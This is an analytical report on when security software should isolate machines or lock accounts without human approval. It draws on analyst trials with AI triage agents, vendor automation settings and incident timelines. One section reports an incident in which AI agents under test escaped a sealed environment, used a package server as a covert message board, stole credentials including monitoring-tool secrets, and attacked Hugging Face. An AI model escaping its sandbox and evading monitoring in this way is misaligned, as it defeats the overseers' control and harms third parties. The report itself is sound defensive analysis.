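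With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails they found with the share of emails they labeled malicious that really were, rose by 77%. Both figures assume that the agent closes every email it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest. In the trial, however, the analysts reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the gains from their work on the ones the agent had flagged. He attributes 83% of the increase in speed to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

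The headline gain also assumes an agent that is never wrong. With an agent that is 80% accurate and a queue with more malicious emails, the gain falls to about threefold. When analysts worked through the full queue, those with the agent finished only 11% sooner, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The agent made people slower on malicious emails. They spent 2.8 minutes on each, compared with 1.9 minutes in the control group. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but the totals for 25 emails make sense only in minutes.) The extra time may have been useful, but if containment requests worked the same way, a reviewer with an AI assistant would take longest on the real attacks.

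Badlani and Bansal cite the trial, including the extra time spent on malicious emails, to support their argument about decision latency. They read it as showing the benefit of removing people from the parts of the work where speed matters most. The trial does support letting software sort a queue, but it provides no evidence about the delay between an alert and an authorised action, because no analyst in it authorised an action.

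We learn more about approval from the planted errors. The table gives the share of analysts' answers that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw a verdict, so its figures show how often people reached the same answer as the agent on their own.

| Agent's verdict | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
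| "Harmless", correctly | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrongly | 46% | 17% |

Bono finds no sign that analysts rubber-stamped the agent's accusations, since the two groups judged them about equally well, but both groups accepted about half of the false ones. If people reviewed containment proposals with the same accuracy, they would catch fewer than half of the wrongful ones. With the trial's rates in the cost inequality, isolating a laptop immediately would beat waiting for a two-minute review once the chance of a real attack exceeded about 5%, rather than 14%. Judging an email differs from deciding whether to cut off a colleague's machine, so this is only an indication of how much depends on the reviewer's accuracy.

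The agent's "harmless" verdicts misled analysts. Those who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while analysts who saw no verdict missed 17%. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check what the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. That may be right for phishing reports, because there are many of them and a single missed email is often harmless.

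For containment, Canale's 17 dismissed attacks suggest that people should check the model's dismissals without seeing its verdict. A policy that automates isolation and leaves dismissals to a person could fail if the person sees "benign" at the top of every alert. Reviewing without the verdict takes longer because the reviewer has to start from the evidence. A SOC could do it for a random sample of dismissals and use the results to estimate how many attacks the model is dismissing.

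### Timing the decision itself

The trial's two to three minutes per email cover only the time between opening a case and deciding it, so they don't estimate approval latency. The analysts had set the time aside, and each email came with its screenshots, links and attachments already prepared. An approver may be asleep or in a meeting when the request arrives, and may have to call someone to find out what a server does, delays that high triage accuracy doesn't shorten.

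*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on intrusion alerts, with similar times. Participants took 187 seconds per alert on their own and 142 seconds when an AI assistant pointed out the relevant features once, and their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%. When the assistant helped over several rounds instead, they took 183 seconds and were no more accurate than without it. The percentages are consistent with only 13 people judging four alerts under each condition. None recognised the false alarm unaided, and about half did with the one-time help. People in Bono's trial also found it hard to clear something that a machine had flagged.

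In these experiments the correct answers are known, which is often not the case in a working SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a live SOC and seven tickets that the assistant classified as malicious but the analysts closed as benign. In one, the assistant was clearly wrong: it treated a malware sample that the alert mentioned only as background as if it had been found on the machine. Either classification could be defended for the other six. Five of those depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a detection rule had matched. A log would record all seven as rejections, and nobody could calculate the reviewers' error rate from it without first deciding which classification was correct in those six.

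*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes CyberAlly, an assistant that needed approval to restart a service. Once analysts trusted it, it could act on its own while they monitored it and reversed unintended blocks. In one event, attackers falsified tide readings to disrupt a port, and resolution times clustered below 40 minutes. These times cover the whole response and don't separate out the time spent on approvals.

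No published experiment appears to time people as they approve or reject proposed containment. Researchers could adapt Bono's design to do this fairly easily. They would replace the emails with requests to isolate particular machines, include some unjustified ones, send them to on-call staff at unannounced hours and time the answers. They could randomly assign half of the reviewers to see the model's verdict and half to see only the evidence.

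## Automatic containment in working security operations

Microsoft Defender, security software for computers and accounts, can disconnect a laptop from the network without human approval. At some organisations, it waits up to a week for approval before cleaning up a suspicious file. Vendors' product documentation shows which actions require approval and, in some cases, what the software does if nobody responds.

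### Approval in Microsoft Defender

Defender isolates machines through a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and online applications into one incident. If the evidence of an attack is strong enough, it identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using and acts on them at once. Microsoft describes four main actions:

- Containing a device makes other computers that run Defender refuse to communicate with it.
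- Isolating a device blocks nearly all traffic on the compromised computer itself. This action is in preview, and Microsoft supports it only on workstations.
- Disabling a user suspends the account in the organisation's directory.
- Containing a user leaves the account enabled but restricts its log-ins and file access on protected computers.

The customer's security team can undo all of these actions. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, the team releases the device or re-enables the account from a central console after investigating. Isolation also ends automatically after a set period, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports.

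Customers choose an automation level for each group of devices. Microsoft explains that at the "semi" levels, people approve the clean-up of files, but attack disruption, including device isolation, still runs without approval. To exempt a whole group, the customer has to choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation on those devices.

For files, the default when nobody answers is the opposite. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a level at which every file clean-up waits for approval, and a request left unanswered for seven days counts as rejected. Microsoft also gives people a week to approve actions against malicious email.

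That level is the default for customers who signed up before 16 August 2020 and never defined device groups. Later customers get full automation. *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a post by the managed security vendor Everywan, points out that an older customer's software may have spent years proposing clean-ups that nobody approves. The ransomware attacks in Huntress' data took 20 hours on average, so a request that stays open for 168 hours will usually be useless long before it expires. Microsoft also warns that malware may spread under this setting while an action waits for approval.

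Defender also asks for approval when an automated investigation expands to ten or more devices, according to Everywan. This limits the damage from a wrong verdict, but it adds a wait for human approval when malware is spreading widely. Microsoft's *MC1411577* (2026), a notice to customers, announced that automated investigation would become part of the antivirus software by early September 2026 and that analysts could no longer start one manually. Everywan notes that the announcement doesn't mention an end to pending approvals.

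### Timed blocks and standing permissions

Darktrace's software acts on behaviour that is unusual for a particular device. Darktrace reports that when the software detected ransomware at one customer, it blocked the device's unusual connections for five minutes, then quarantined the device for 24 hours. In Human Confirmation Mode, the software takes such actions only after a person confirms them. Nobody did in the attack that Heinemeyer described, so the software didn't act.

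Check Point, another security vendor, lets administrators tick a box to require approval before a device is isolated. Its *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* starts when a log entry shows that a device is infected. Check Point recommends leaving the box empty, in which case the software isolates the device immediately, for one day by default. If the administrator ticks the box, the software seems to ask for approval again when the isolation expires. Check Point doesn't specify what happens if the administrator never replies.

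Managed detection services usually need customers' permission in advance because they work on other companies' networks. ReliaQuest's guide to deciding what to permit advises customers to skip approval only for detections that are right at least 80% of the time. After someone clicks a phishing link, for example, the software might temporarily lock the account and isolate the device, but only if it is a user's device. Customers can also list devices that the software may isolate outside business hours, and exempt senior staff from account locks.

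An 80% threshold allows one wrongful action in five, but that is cautious enough for laptops. With the illustrative costs used earlier, isolating a laptop immediately was cheaper than even an instant review when more than 26% of alerts were real. For the server that cost $500,000 to isolate by mistake, more than 90% had to be real. An 80% threshold would be too low for that server, so ReliaQuest's rule depends on its restriction to user devices.

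Reaching 80% may also be hard. ReliaQuest gives the example of a detection rule that fires 1,000 times a month and is wrong 95% of the time. Even if cross-checking with other tools keeps all 50 real alerts, it has to remove all but 12 of the 950 false ones to reach 80%.

The exemption for senior staff is harder to defend. A finance director's account is an attractive target, and unless the company also names someone to call about it, that account will get a slower response than any other in the company.

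*Governing Autonomous Response*, from another vendor, Vijilan, recommends a trial period in which software proposes actions and people carry them out. It then recommends automating host isolation and session suspension first, which it describes as narrow and reversible.

In Elastic's *What is an agentic security operations platform?*, language-model agents investigate the alert, assemble a case and prepare the response, and an analyst approves the response before it runs. Elastic is inconsistent about whether approval is required for every action or only "significant" ones. It also argues that containment has to be faster than a human queue, but its own process makes containment wait in a queue for human approval. Its estimate that the whole response takes seconds to minutes is plausible only if an analyst is already watching.

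Elastic calls this arrangement "human on the loop". Badlani and Bansal use the same phrase for software that acts on its own within set limits, so a buyer can't tell from the label what happens when the analyst doesn't reply and would need to ask. Elastic doesn't cover that case.

A customer can also withhold the containment tools from an AI assistant. Darktrace lets customers connect outside AI assistants to its products in a read-only mode, which hides every tool that changes data.

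| System | Trigger | Permitted action | Who can reverse it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, attack disruption | High-confidence incident | Contain or isolate devices; contain or disable accounts | Security team; isolation also expires | The action has already run |
| Microsoft, approval for all folders | File judged to need clean-up | Clean up the file | Security team | Rejected after seven days |
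| Darktrace, active mode | Unusual behaviour | Block some or all of a device's traffic | Not given; blocks expire | The block runs, then expires |
| Heinemeyer, Human Confirmation Mode | Unusual behaviour | The same, after approval | Not given | No action |
| Check Point, automatic setting | Infected device | Isolate the device | Not given; isolation expires | Isolation runs for a day by default |
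| ReliaQuest, recommended rule | Detection right at least 80% of the time | Lock accounts temporarily; isolate user devices | Analysts | The action has already run |
| Elastic | Case prepared by agents | Response the analyst approves | Analyst can override beforehand | Not given |

### What happens when the block expires

An isolation that lapses unless someone confirms it limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it can also let a real intruder resume the attack. Kelly (2026), in *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation that allowed Darktrace's software to act by itself. The intruders probably got in through a firewall appliance in mid-October 2025, and sent more than 80 GB of data to an online storage service in late December. The software blocked suspicious connections, but the blocks expired before the customer had removed the intruders,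 who encrypted data in January.

Kelly presents the case as a warning about people who can't respond quickly enough, but removing an approval step would not have helped. The software could already block activity without approval, and the intruders were inside for three months. The customer needed someone to follow up on the blocks and remove the intruders.

The right duration therefore depends on how long people take to follow up. In the earlier log of ten approval requests, a five-minute isolation would have expired before the answer came in five cases, while a one-hour isolation would have lasted until the answer came in eight. Even a full day is too short for a team that works only on weekdays, because an isolation that starts at 8pm on Friday ends 36 hours before anyone arrives at 8am on Monday.

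Keeping the machine isolated until someone releases it solves that problem, but a false alarm on Friday then keeps it isolated all weekend. That is tolerable for most laptops, though not for a server that takes customers' orders. The organisation could set a different isolation period for each class of machine.

The software can also ask for approval first and act if nobody answers in time. With a ten-minute limit, the approver in the log would have decided seven of the ten requests, and the software would have acted on the other three at minute ten. All ten would have met the 13-minute deadline in the hypothetical case.

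None of the vendors above documents this as a standard setting. A team could probably build it in Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and analyses security logs. Packt's *Exploring more playbook actions* explains that an automated workflow in Sentinel can limit how long it waits for a person. Without a limit, the workflow can stay open for 90 days by default.

The drawback is that false alarms at 3am also go unanswered, so the software would act on nearly all of them. Containing a laptop while its owner is asleep does little harm. Servers that run payroll or backups overnight would need a different rule, or an approver who is awake.

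### What vendors have measured

Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to download more malware. Defender raised its first alerts at 09:23:20 and isolated the computer 128 seconds later.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First alert to decision | 102 seconds |
| Decision to start of isolation | 14 seconds |
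| Start of isolation to completion | 12 seconds |

Correlating and assessing the evidence took about 80% of the time, even with no person involved. Microsoft says a human delay could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain a lasting foothold. That is possible, but the attacker hadn't tried to reach another machine, and we can't tell from one successful case what would have happened during a five-minute wait.

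The 128 seconds are also measured from the alert, not from the attacker's entry. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but in its list of attack techniques, this happened at about 09:23:20. Isolation therefore came between two and 55 minutes after the user opened the file. At 55 minutes, the software would have taken longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

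In another vendor account of a single success, Darktrace reports a faster response, which came one second after its software detected ransomware. The attacker had encrypted four files by then.

Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for containment, based on data from customers' systems. Precision is the share of detections that are real attacks, so this figure is the p in the cost inequality, not the kind of accuracy that Axelsson warned about. If the figure holds for a particular customer, acting at once is cheaper than even an instant review, including for the $500,000 server.

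But Microsoft grades its own detections, combining expert review with machine-learning outputs and correlation across products, which also help trigger the action. Harmless activity that is mistaken for an attack during detection may therefore be mistaken for one again during grading. An average over all customers can also hide frequent false alarms at a customer whose administrators routinely do things that resemble an attack. Precision also doesn't account for attacks that Defender missed.

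Microsoft also reports that its software removed 40% more high-confidence malware for customers using full automation than for those on lower settings. Unanswered approval requests could explain much of that gap. But customers chose or inherited their settings, so the groups may differ in other ways, including how much malware they faced. The figure also covers removing malicious files, not isolating machines, and it is at least two years old, since Microsoft was already attributing it to "the past year" in 2024.

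Published results for language-model agents mostly concern triage. CrowdStrike claims that its triage agent is more than 98% accurate and saves over 40 hours a week. Badlani and Bansal cite these figures but warn that they come from the vendor. VentureBeat describes a result with the same numbers as 98% agreement with human experts. However, if only 2% of alerts were real, software that dismissed every alert would also agree with a perfect analyst 98% of the time.

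None of these vendors reports how often customers reverse an automatic containment. It would be useful to know the share of contained machines that teams released because the alarm was false, and how long each machine was offline. A count of all releases wouldn't be enough, because teams also release machines after cleaning up a real infection.

### How many teams let containment run unattended

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many security teams let systems contain threats without human approval. The surveys that Badlani and Bansal cite cover detection and alert handling, which come before that decision. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, surveyed 1,450 practitioners for its 2026 report and found an average of 2,992 alerts a day, 63% of which went unaddressed. In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 73% of teams named false positives as their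 main difficulty in detection.

Automating approval doesn't help with unaddressed alerts, because they never produce an approval request. An automatic rule that also skips triage would help, but only if it is right often enough, and the SANS result suggests that many rules aren't.

Adoption figures for particular tools are little more informative. Gartner put "AI SOC agents" at 1% to 5% market penetration in 2025, but a SOC can automate containment without a language model, and one that buys an agent may still require a person to approve every action. Default settings probably matter more. Every customer that has the necessary products and has accepted Microsoft's defaults may already have unattended containment, including some that would tell a survey that a person approves everything.

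A good survey would therefore ask about specific actions, such as isolating a laptop, isolating a server or disabling an administrator's account, and ask respondents to check the setting before answering.

### What Badlani and Bansal would automate, and what Hutchins would

Badlani and Bansal argue that defenders should take people out of the steps where speed matters most, because attackers can act quickly. Their main example is JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in July 2026. A language-model agent carried out the whole attack, and when one log-in failed, it found a working alternative in 31 seconds.

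The paper proposes automating triage, gathering context, searching logs, looking up threat reports and drafting detection rules, none of which stops an intruder. Isolating production hosts, blocking network segments and revoking privileged credentials do stop intruders, and these are among the actions the paper reserves for people. It places revoking other credentials between the two groups and doesn't discuss ordinary laptops.

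Their proposal would shorten the investigation, I, but keep the approval latency, P, for the most powerful forms of containment. By their own standard, a person who takes two minutes to approve isolating a production server is too slow against an attacker who adapts in 31 seconds.

They accept this because a wrongful isolation may be irreversible. But reversibility affects only C, the cost of a mistake. The decision also depends on L, the loss if the attacker gets through, which can also be irreversible. In the earlier example, isolating the $500,000 server immediately was cheaper than waiting for a 15-minute review when the chance of a real attack exceeded 51%.

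Writing on MalwareTech, Hutchins says he thinks AI-run attacks are still rare and that replacing SOC analysts with generative AI is an unproven fix for the wrong problem. Yet he would let software take more containment actions without human approval than Badlani and Bansal would. He believes that software that detects credential dumping should disconnect the machine from both the internet and the internal network, and lock the stolen credentials, before anyone investigates.

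He argues that these alerts are nearly always real and that a few minutes of an employee's work is unlikely to be worth risking the whole network. This argument is about p and L, and it holds even if no attacker ever uses AI, because a human intruder with a copied password hash is fast enough.

Hutchins disagrees with Badlani and Bansal about privileged accounts. Intruders dump credentials largely to get into an administrator's account, which Hutchins would lock at once, while Badlani and Bansal would wait for a person to approve. They may not disagree about machines, since Hutchins writes about endpoints and uses an employee as his example, so he may not intend to isolate production servers automatically.

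For an individual administrator's account, Hutchins has the better case if the company can replace the credentials quickly. Isolating the machine but waiting for permission to lock the account leaves the attacker able to use the account, which is the more dangerous of the two. The case for asking permission first is stronger when many services depend on the same account.

Badlani and Bansal propose the better method for deciding when a rule is ready. They would first have the software make recommendations without acting, compare its recommendations with the team's decisions, and then let it act on its own, one alert type at a time. They would also keep sending analysts a sample of the alerts the software handles, so that people stay able to judge its work.

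A stricter accuracy standard requires more evidence. If alerts are independent, 14 correct verdicts in a row are enough to be 95% confident that a rule is right more than 80% of the time. Being equally confident that it is right more than 99% of the time takes 299. VentureBeat suggests 30 days of validation for simple workflows, but few companies would see 299 credential-dumping alerts in that time. A vendor can pool results from thousands of customers, which is a good reason to use its figures as a starting point.

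### Whether isolation and lockout are easily undone

Hutchins argues that a company can always reconnect a machine and unlock an account, but can't reverse a ransomware attack. The commands to isolate a machine or lock an account can indeed be reversed, but the disruption they cause varies a great deal.

Badlani and Bansal point out that revoking a credential is trivial to reverse if the company reissues credentials automatically, and close to irreversible if a replacement takes a support ticket and two business days. Someone who can't work without the account might lose ten minutes in the first case and 16 working hours in the second, almost a hundred times as long. A company could make this lockout safer to automate by speeding up replacement, even without improving its detection.

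Accounts that programs use are harder to contain. Locking one may stop every service that depends on it, and unlocking it may not restart them. If the password really was stolen, unlocking the account without changing it lets the intruder back in. Someone has to change the password everywhere the services use it, which is why Hutchins wants companies to be able to replace every credential automatically on command.

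Some containment is too easy to undo. Microsoft warns that if a company's own software regularly checks whether all current employees have working accounts, it could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled, while the attack is still under way.

Automatic isolation can also take effect too late. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a secondary account of Microsoft's documentation, says Defender keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a device that is offline. A laptop could therefore lose its connection on Wednesday because of an alert from Monday. Anyone who dismisses the alert before then should also check that the isolation command is no longer pending. Containing a device doesn't have this delay, because other computers block it.

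Reconnecting a server also doesn't recover the orders it missed or a payment that had to go out by noon. Badlani and Bansal's case for caution is strongest for such servers, and vendors seem to share that caution. Microsoft automatically isolates only workstations, and for critical machines it blocks selected traffic instead. Narrower blocks protect less but cause less disruption when applied by mistake. Hutchins' claim holds up well for an ordinary laptop.

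### Slowing the intruder down

A company can also make approval less urgent by giving the intruder fewer ways to spread. Each of Hutchins' three main measures blocks a different route from the first machine to the next.

Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps password hashes in a separate virtual environment that the main operating system can't read. An intruder who takes over a laptop and tries to dump its credentials gets nothing useful, but the attempt can still trigger an alert and automatic isolation of the laptop.

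Companies often set up computers in bulk with the same local administrator password. If those accounts can log in remotely, an intruder who copies the password hash from one computer can use it to log in to the others until he finds credentials for a more privileged account. The Windows Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) gives each computer a different local administrator password, so a copied hash works only on the computer it came from.

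Network segmentation uses firewall rules to restrict which machines can connect to each other. Employees' laptops rarely need to connect directly to one another, so a company can block most of that traffic with little disruption. Even with a valid password, an intruder then has to find a permitted path.

If breakout times are exponentially distributed, the chance of a breakout during the wait for approval depends only on the ratio of the wait to the mean breakout time. Cutting the wait from 15 minutes to two reduces that ratio by a factor of 7.5. A company that kept its 15-minute wait would get the same benefit if it raised the mean breakout time from 29 minutes to about three hours and 40 minutes. Under the cost inequality, either change would raise the threshold for isolating a laptop without asking from 4% to 14%.

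Hutchins gives no measurements of how much these defences lengthen breakout time, so a 7.5-fold increase is only an illustration. The effect will also depend on how the intruder got in. Many intruders in ReliaQuest's data already had high privileges. Credential Guard can't protect an administrator's password that has already been stolen, and LAPS doesn't cover accounts that work across the whole company. Segmentation would still restrict where such an intruder could go, and so would Hutchins' rule that the most powerful administrator accounts should never log in remotely to employees' computers.

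Hutchins recommends that companies run exercises in which a hired attacker starts with control of a workstation or an employee's account and uses only techniques that real criminals use. If a company times how long the attacker takes to reach a second machine, before and after it adds a defence, it can compare the breakout time on its own network with its approval latency.

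## Incident reports of late and wrongful containment

Inquiries into real attacks sometimes record when the first alert came, who could have acted on it and when they did. Four incidents since 2013 have a usable timeline from an official inquiry, testimony to Congress or one of the organisations involved.

- In late 2013, criminals stole 40 million card numbers from Target, an American retailer. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies largely on press reports.
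- In May 2021, ransomware disabled most of the computer systems of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. Its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).
- The same month, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, stopped pumping after an employee found a ransom note. Its chief executive, Blount, described the morning in written testimony to a House committee.
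- In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts.

The last incident takes two rows in the table because either company could have stopped the attack.

| Organisation | First usable alert | Who could act | Decision to contain | Containment took effect |
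|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | About 28 November 2013 | Security team | Not given | 15 December, for most of the malware |
| HSE | 31 March 2021 | No single person in charge of cybersecurity | 14 May, 05:10 | Under way by 07:28 |
| Colonial Pipeline | 7 May 2021, just before 05:00 | Any employee | Between 05:00 and 05:55 | 06:10 |
| OpenAI | 27 June 2026 | Not given; on-call staff advised | 5 July for one server, 20 July for the whole test | The same days |
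| Hugging Face | About 11 July 2026 | Security team | Not given | 13 July, around 14:14 UTC |

### Alerts that led to no request

Target's antivirus software noticed malicious behaviour on a server around Thanksgiving, 28 November. On 30 November, the attackers installed a program there to send stolen card data out of the network, and a second security product, from FireEye, raised an urgent alert. The data began to leave on 2 December. Target therefore had about two days to delete the program or isolate the server, which might have kept the data inside.

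FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Target's security team did not respond to the alerts or allow the automatic deletion. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. Target took three more days to confirm the breach and remove most of the malware, and the theft affected cards used as late as 18 December.

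The alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee thinks staff may have taken it for a false alarm if the system often raised them. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief told senators the company was questioning "the judgments that were made at that time". This suggests that somebody looked at the alerts and dismissed them. If so, approval delay played no part, because the investigation ended without anyone requesting approval.

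The case resembles that of the Darktrace customer in Heinemeyer's account, whose software recommended blocks that nobody approved. Here too, someone who acted on the alert the next morning would probably have been early enough. But deleting one program would not have removed the attackers, who had been in the network since 12 November and had already infected most of the company's tills. They might have reinstalled it, although each attempt would have given the team another alert.

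On 31 March 2021, the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools on an employee's workstation: Cobalt Strike, which gives an intruder remote control, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords and hashes from memory. The software was in "monitor" mode, so it recorded their commands but did not block them.

Hutchins would have software isolate a machine immediately for this kind of alert, and the HSE attack is the best support for his rule among these cases. But it gives little support to the argument that attackers move too fast to wait for human approval. The attacker did almost nothing until 7 May, 50 days after the first infection, when they took over servers and high-privilege accounts. Someone could have taken five weeks to approve isolating the workstation and still been in time.

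The HSE had more chances in the final week:

- On 7 May, the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers, and nobody at the HSE noticed.
- On 12 May, the HSE's security supplier emailed about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan. Staff ran the scan the same day.
- On 13 May, the supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The security team asked the team that ran the servers to restart them.
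- At about 01:00 on 14 May, the attacker launched the ransomware.

Staff answered both emails within the day, which is not slow by the standards of this attack, but they responded with scans and restarts, which don't remove an intruder. The attack went unrecognised, so nobody asked for permission to contain it. PwC blames a lack of expertise and of any process for escalating such alerts. The HSE had about 15 people in its cybersecurity teams, mostly with general IT backgrounds, for an organisation with 70,000 devices. It was also paying for an emergency response service but didn't call it.

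### The same attacker at three other organisations

The attacker also reached Ireland's Department of Health and several hospitals connected to the HSE's network, so the review contains a rough comparison.

One hospital's antivirus software deleted malware from several systems on 11 May. The next day, the hospital hired incident responders, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall settings and warned the HSE. The attackers did not encrypt its systems. PwC calls it Hospital A, but *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, attributes the warning to Beaumont Hospital in Dublin.

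The Department of Health's security supplier contacted it on 13 May. The department brought in responders, who installed endpoint detection software on most of its systems, and the software blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2021) also attributes this to antivirus software and to tools that responders deployed during the investigation.

A hospital that PwC calls Hospital C asked its supplier on 10 May whether it should worry about Cobalt Strike alerts. The supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the files, and the hospital was among those hit on 14 May.

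The two hospitals had days to act and the department had about a day at most, but people made the main decisions in all three cases. Staff at Beaumont kept investigating after the software had deleted the malware, while staff at Hospital C stopped because they believed software had already acted. A team that automates containment therefore has to check that the action worked, and probably has to look for the rest of the intrusion even if it did.

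PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as Beaumont and the department did. That seems right, though Beaumont also had better security software when the attack began.

### From discovery to decision

Once the ransomware was running, the HSE's timeline becomes precise enough to divide into stages.

| Stage on 14 May 2021 | Time taken |
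|---|---|
| Ransomware starts, to first report from a hospital | 110 minutes |
| First report, to finding encryption in the data centre | 106 minutes |
| Finding encryption, to declaring a critical incident | 5 minutes |
| Declaration, to the call that decided to disconnect the network | 29 minutes |

Approval took at most the last 34 of these 250 minutes, or 14%, and probably less, because the network and infrastructure specialists on the 05:10 call seem to have made the decision themselves. About 50 minutes later, the chief executive told the board. Even if the decision had come as soon as staff found the encryption, the ransomware would still have had more than three and a half hours to run. Nobody was watching the antivirus alerts around the clock, and the HSE learned of the attack from hospitals whose systems had stopped working.

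PwC doesn't say when the disconnection was complete, so the time it took to carry out is unknown. It found that authority was unclear between the HSE, the hospitals and the community health organisations. The centre told everyone to power down and wait for instructions, and hospitals had no agreed way to decide for themselves. That confusion probably delayed switching systems back on more than it delayed switching them off.

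Colonial Pipeline had authorised its employees in advance to contain risks. Blount told GBH (2021) that any employee who identifies a risk has "stop work authority" and is expected to contain it immediately. This policy pre-authorises people instead of software, so a person still judges whether to act but does not have to wait for a manager.

On 7 May, the employee who found the note told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the shutdown. Staff began it at about 05:55, about 55 minutes after the note was found, and all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped 15 minutes later. Blount's testimony doesn't give the time of the order, but he told GBH that the supervisor decided immediately. If so, most of the 55-minute delay was due to something other than approval, perhaps preparations to stop the pipeline safely.

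Other accounts attribute the decision to more senior people. Stars and Stripes (2021) describes managers shutting down the pipeline while executives tried to find out what had happened, and MeriTalk's *Colonial Pipeline CEO credits collaboration for DoJ retrieval of part of ransom* says Blount made the decision. His own testimony is the better source. But if accounts disagree about who approved an action, a timestamp for the approval will be hard to find too.

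### A decision to let the test run

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network.

Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The alert came on a Saturday, outside business hours, and people did answer it.

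Of the incidents here, this one has the most clearly recorded human decision against containment, and that decision had nothing to do with speed. In the cost inequality, it belongs to the 1 − s term, the real attacks that a reviewer wrongly rejects, which faster review does not reduce. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. They had a harder judgement to make than most reviewers, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers.

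The package server failed under the agents' activity on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI spent two days applying fixes. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet through another flaw in the same software.

The containment of 5 July was quick but didn't last, like the Darktrace blocks Kelly describes, which expired before anyone had removed the intruders. The leaders responsible for incident response had the authority to keep the tests shut down, but OpenAI says they didn't yet know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had already seen the board on 27 June, and another internal team had seen agents using it in late May.

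If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June but later restarted it with the same flaws, the stop might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

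OpenAI's next important alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Its staff connected the alert to the attack on 20 July and stopped the test. By 25 July, the company had halted all training and use of the main model involved.

### Two days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to stop the attack without knowing who was behind it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first recorded action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's own summary, which puts the attacker's time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days.

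Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If both figures are right, the company detected the intruder within about half a day, and around four-fifths of the intrusion came after detection.

Slow approval could explain more of the delay in this incident than in the others, but the reported two days and the published times don't show how long investigation, decision and execution each took. The attack began on a Saturday, which might have slowed every stage. The team may also have spent the time finding out which credentials and servers the agents were using, since cutting off one server would have left them the others.

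In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, an average of 160 an hour, or about 40 during a 15-minute wait for approval. Most of the actions came within a single day, so the pace was sometimes much higher. The speed argument is about attackers like this one and JadePuffer. Even so, cutting network access an hour after detection would have ended this attack almost two days sooner. Waiting 15 minutes for approval would have reduced that gain only slightly, though the agents could have done a lot in that time.

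The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the hacking tests. What the agents were looking for may have limited the loss as much as the timing of the containment did.

### Costly and mistaken containment

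Colonial's shutdown was fast and very disruptive. The pipeline supplied about 45% of the East Coast's petrol by Blount's estimate, and had about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It stayed shut for six days. KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack* describes panic buying and petrol stations running dry across the Southeast.

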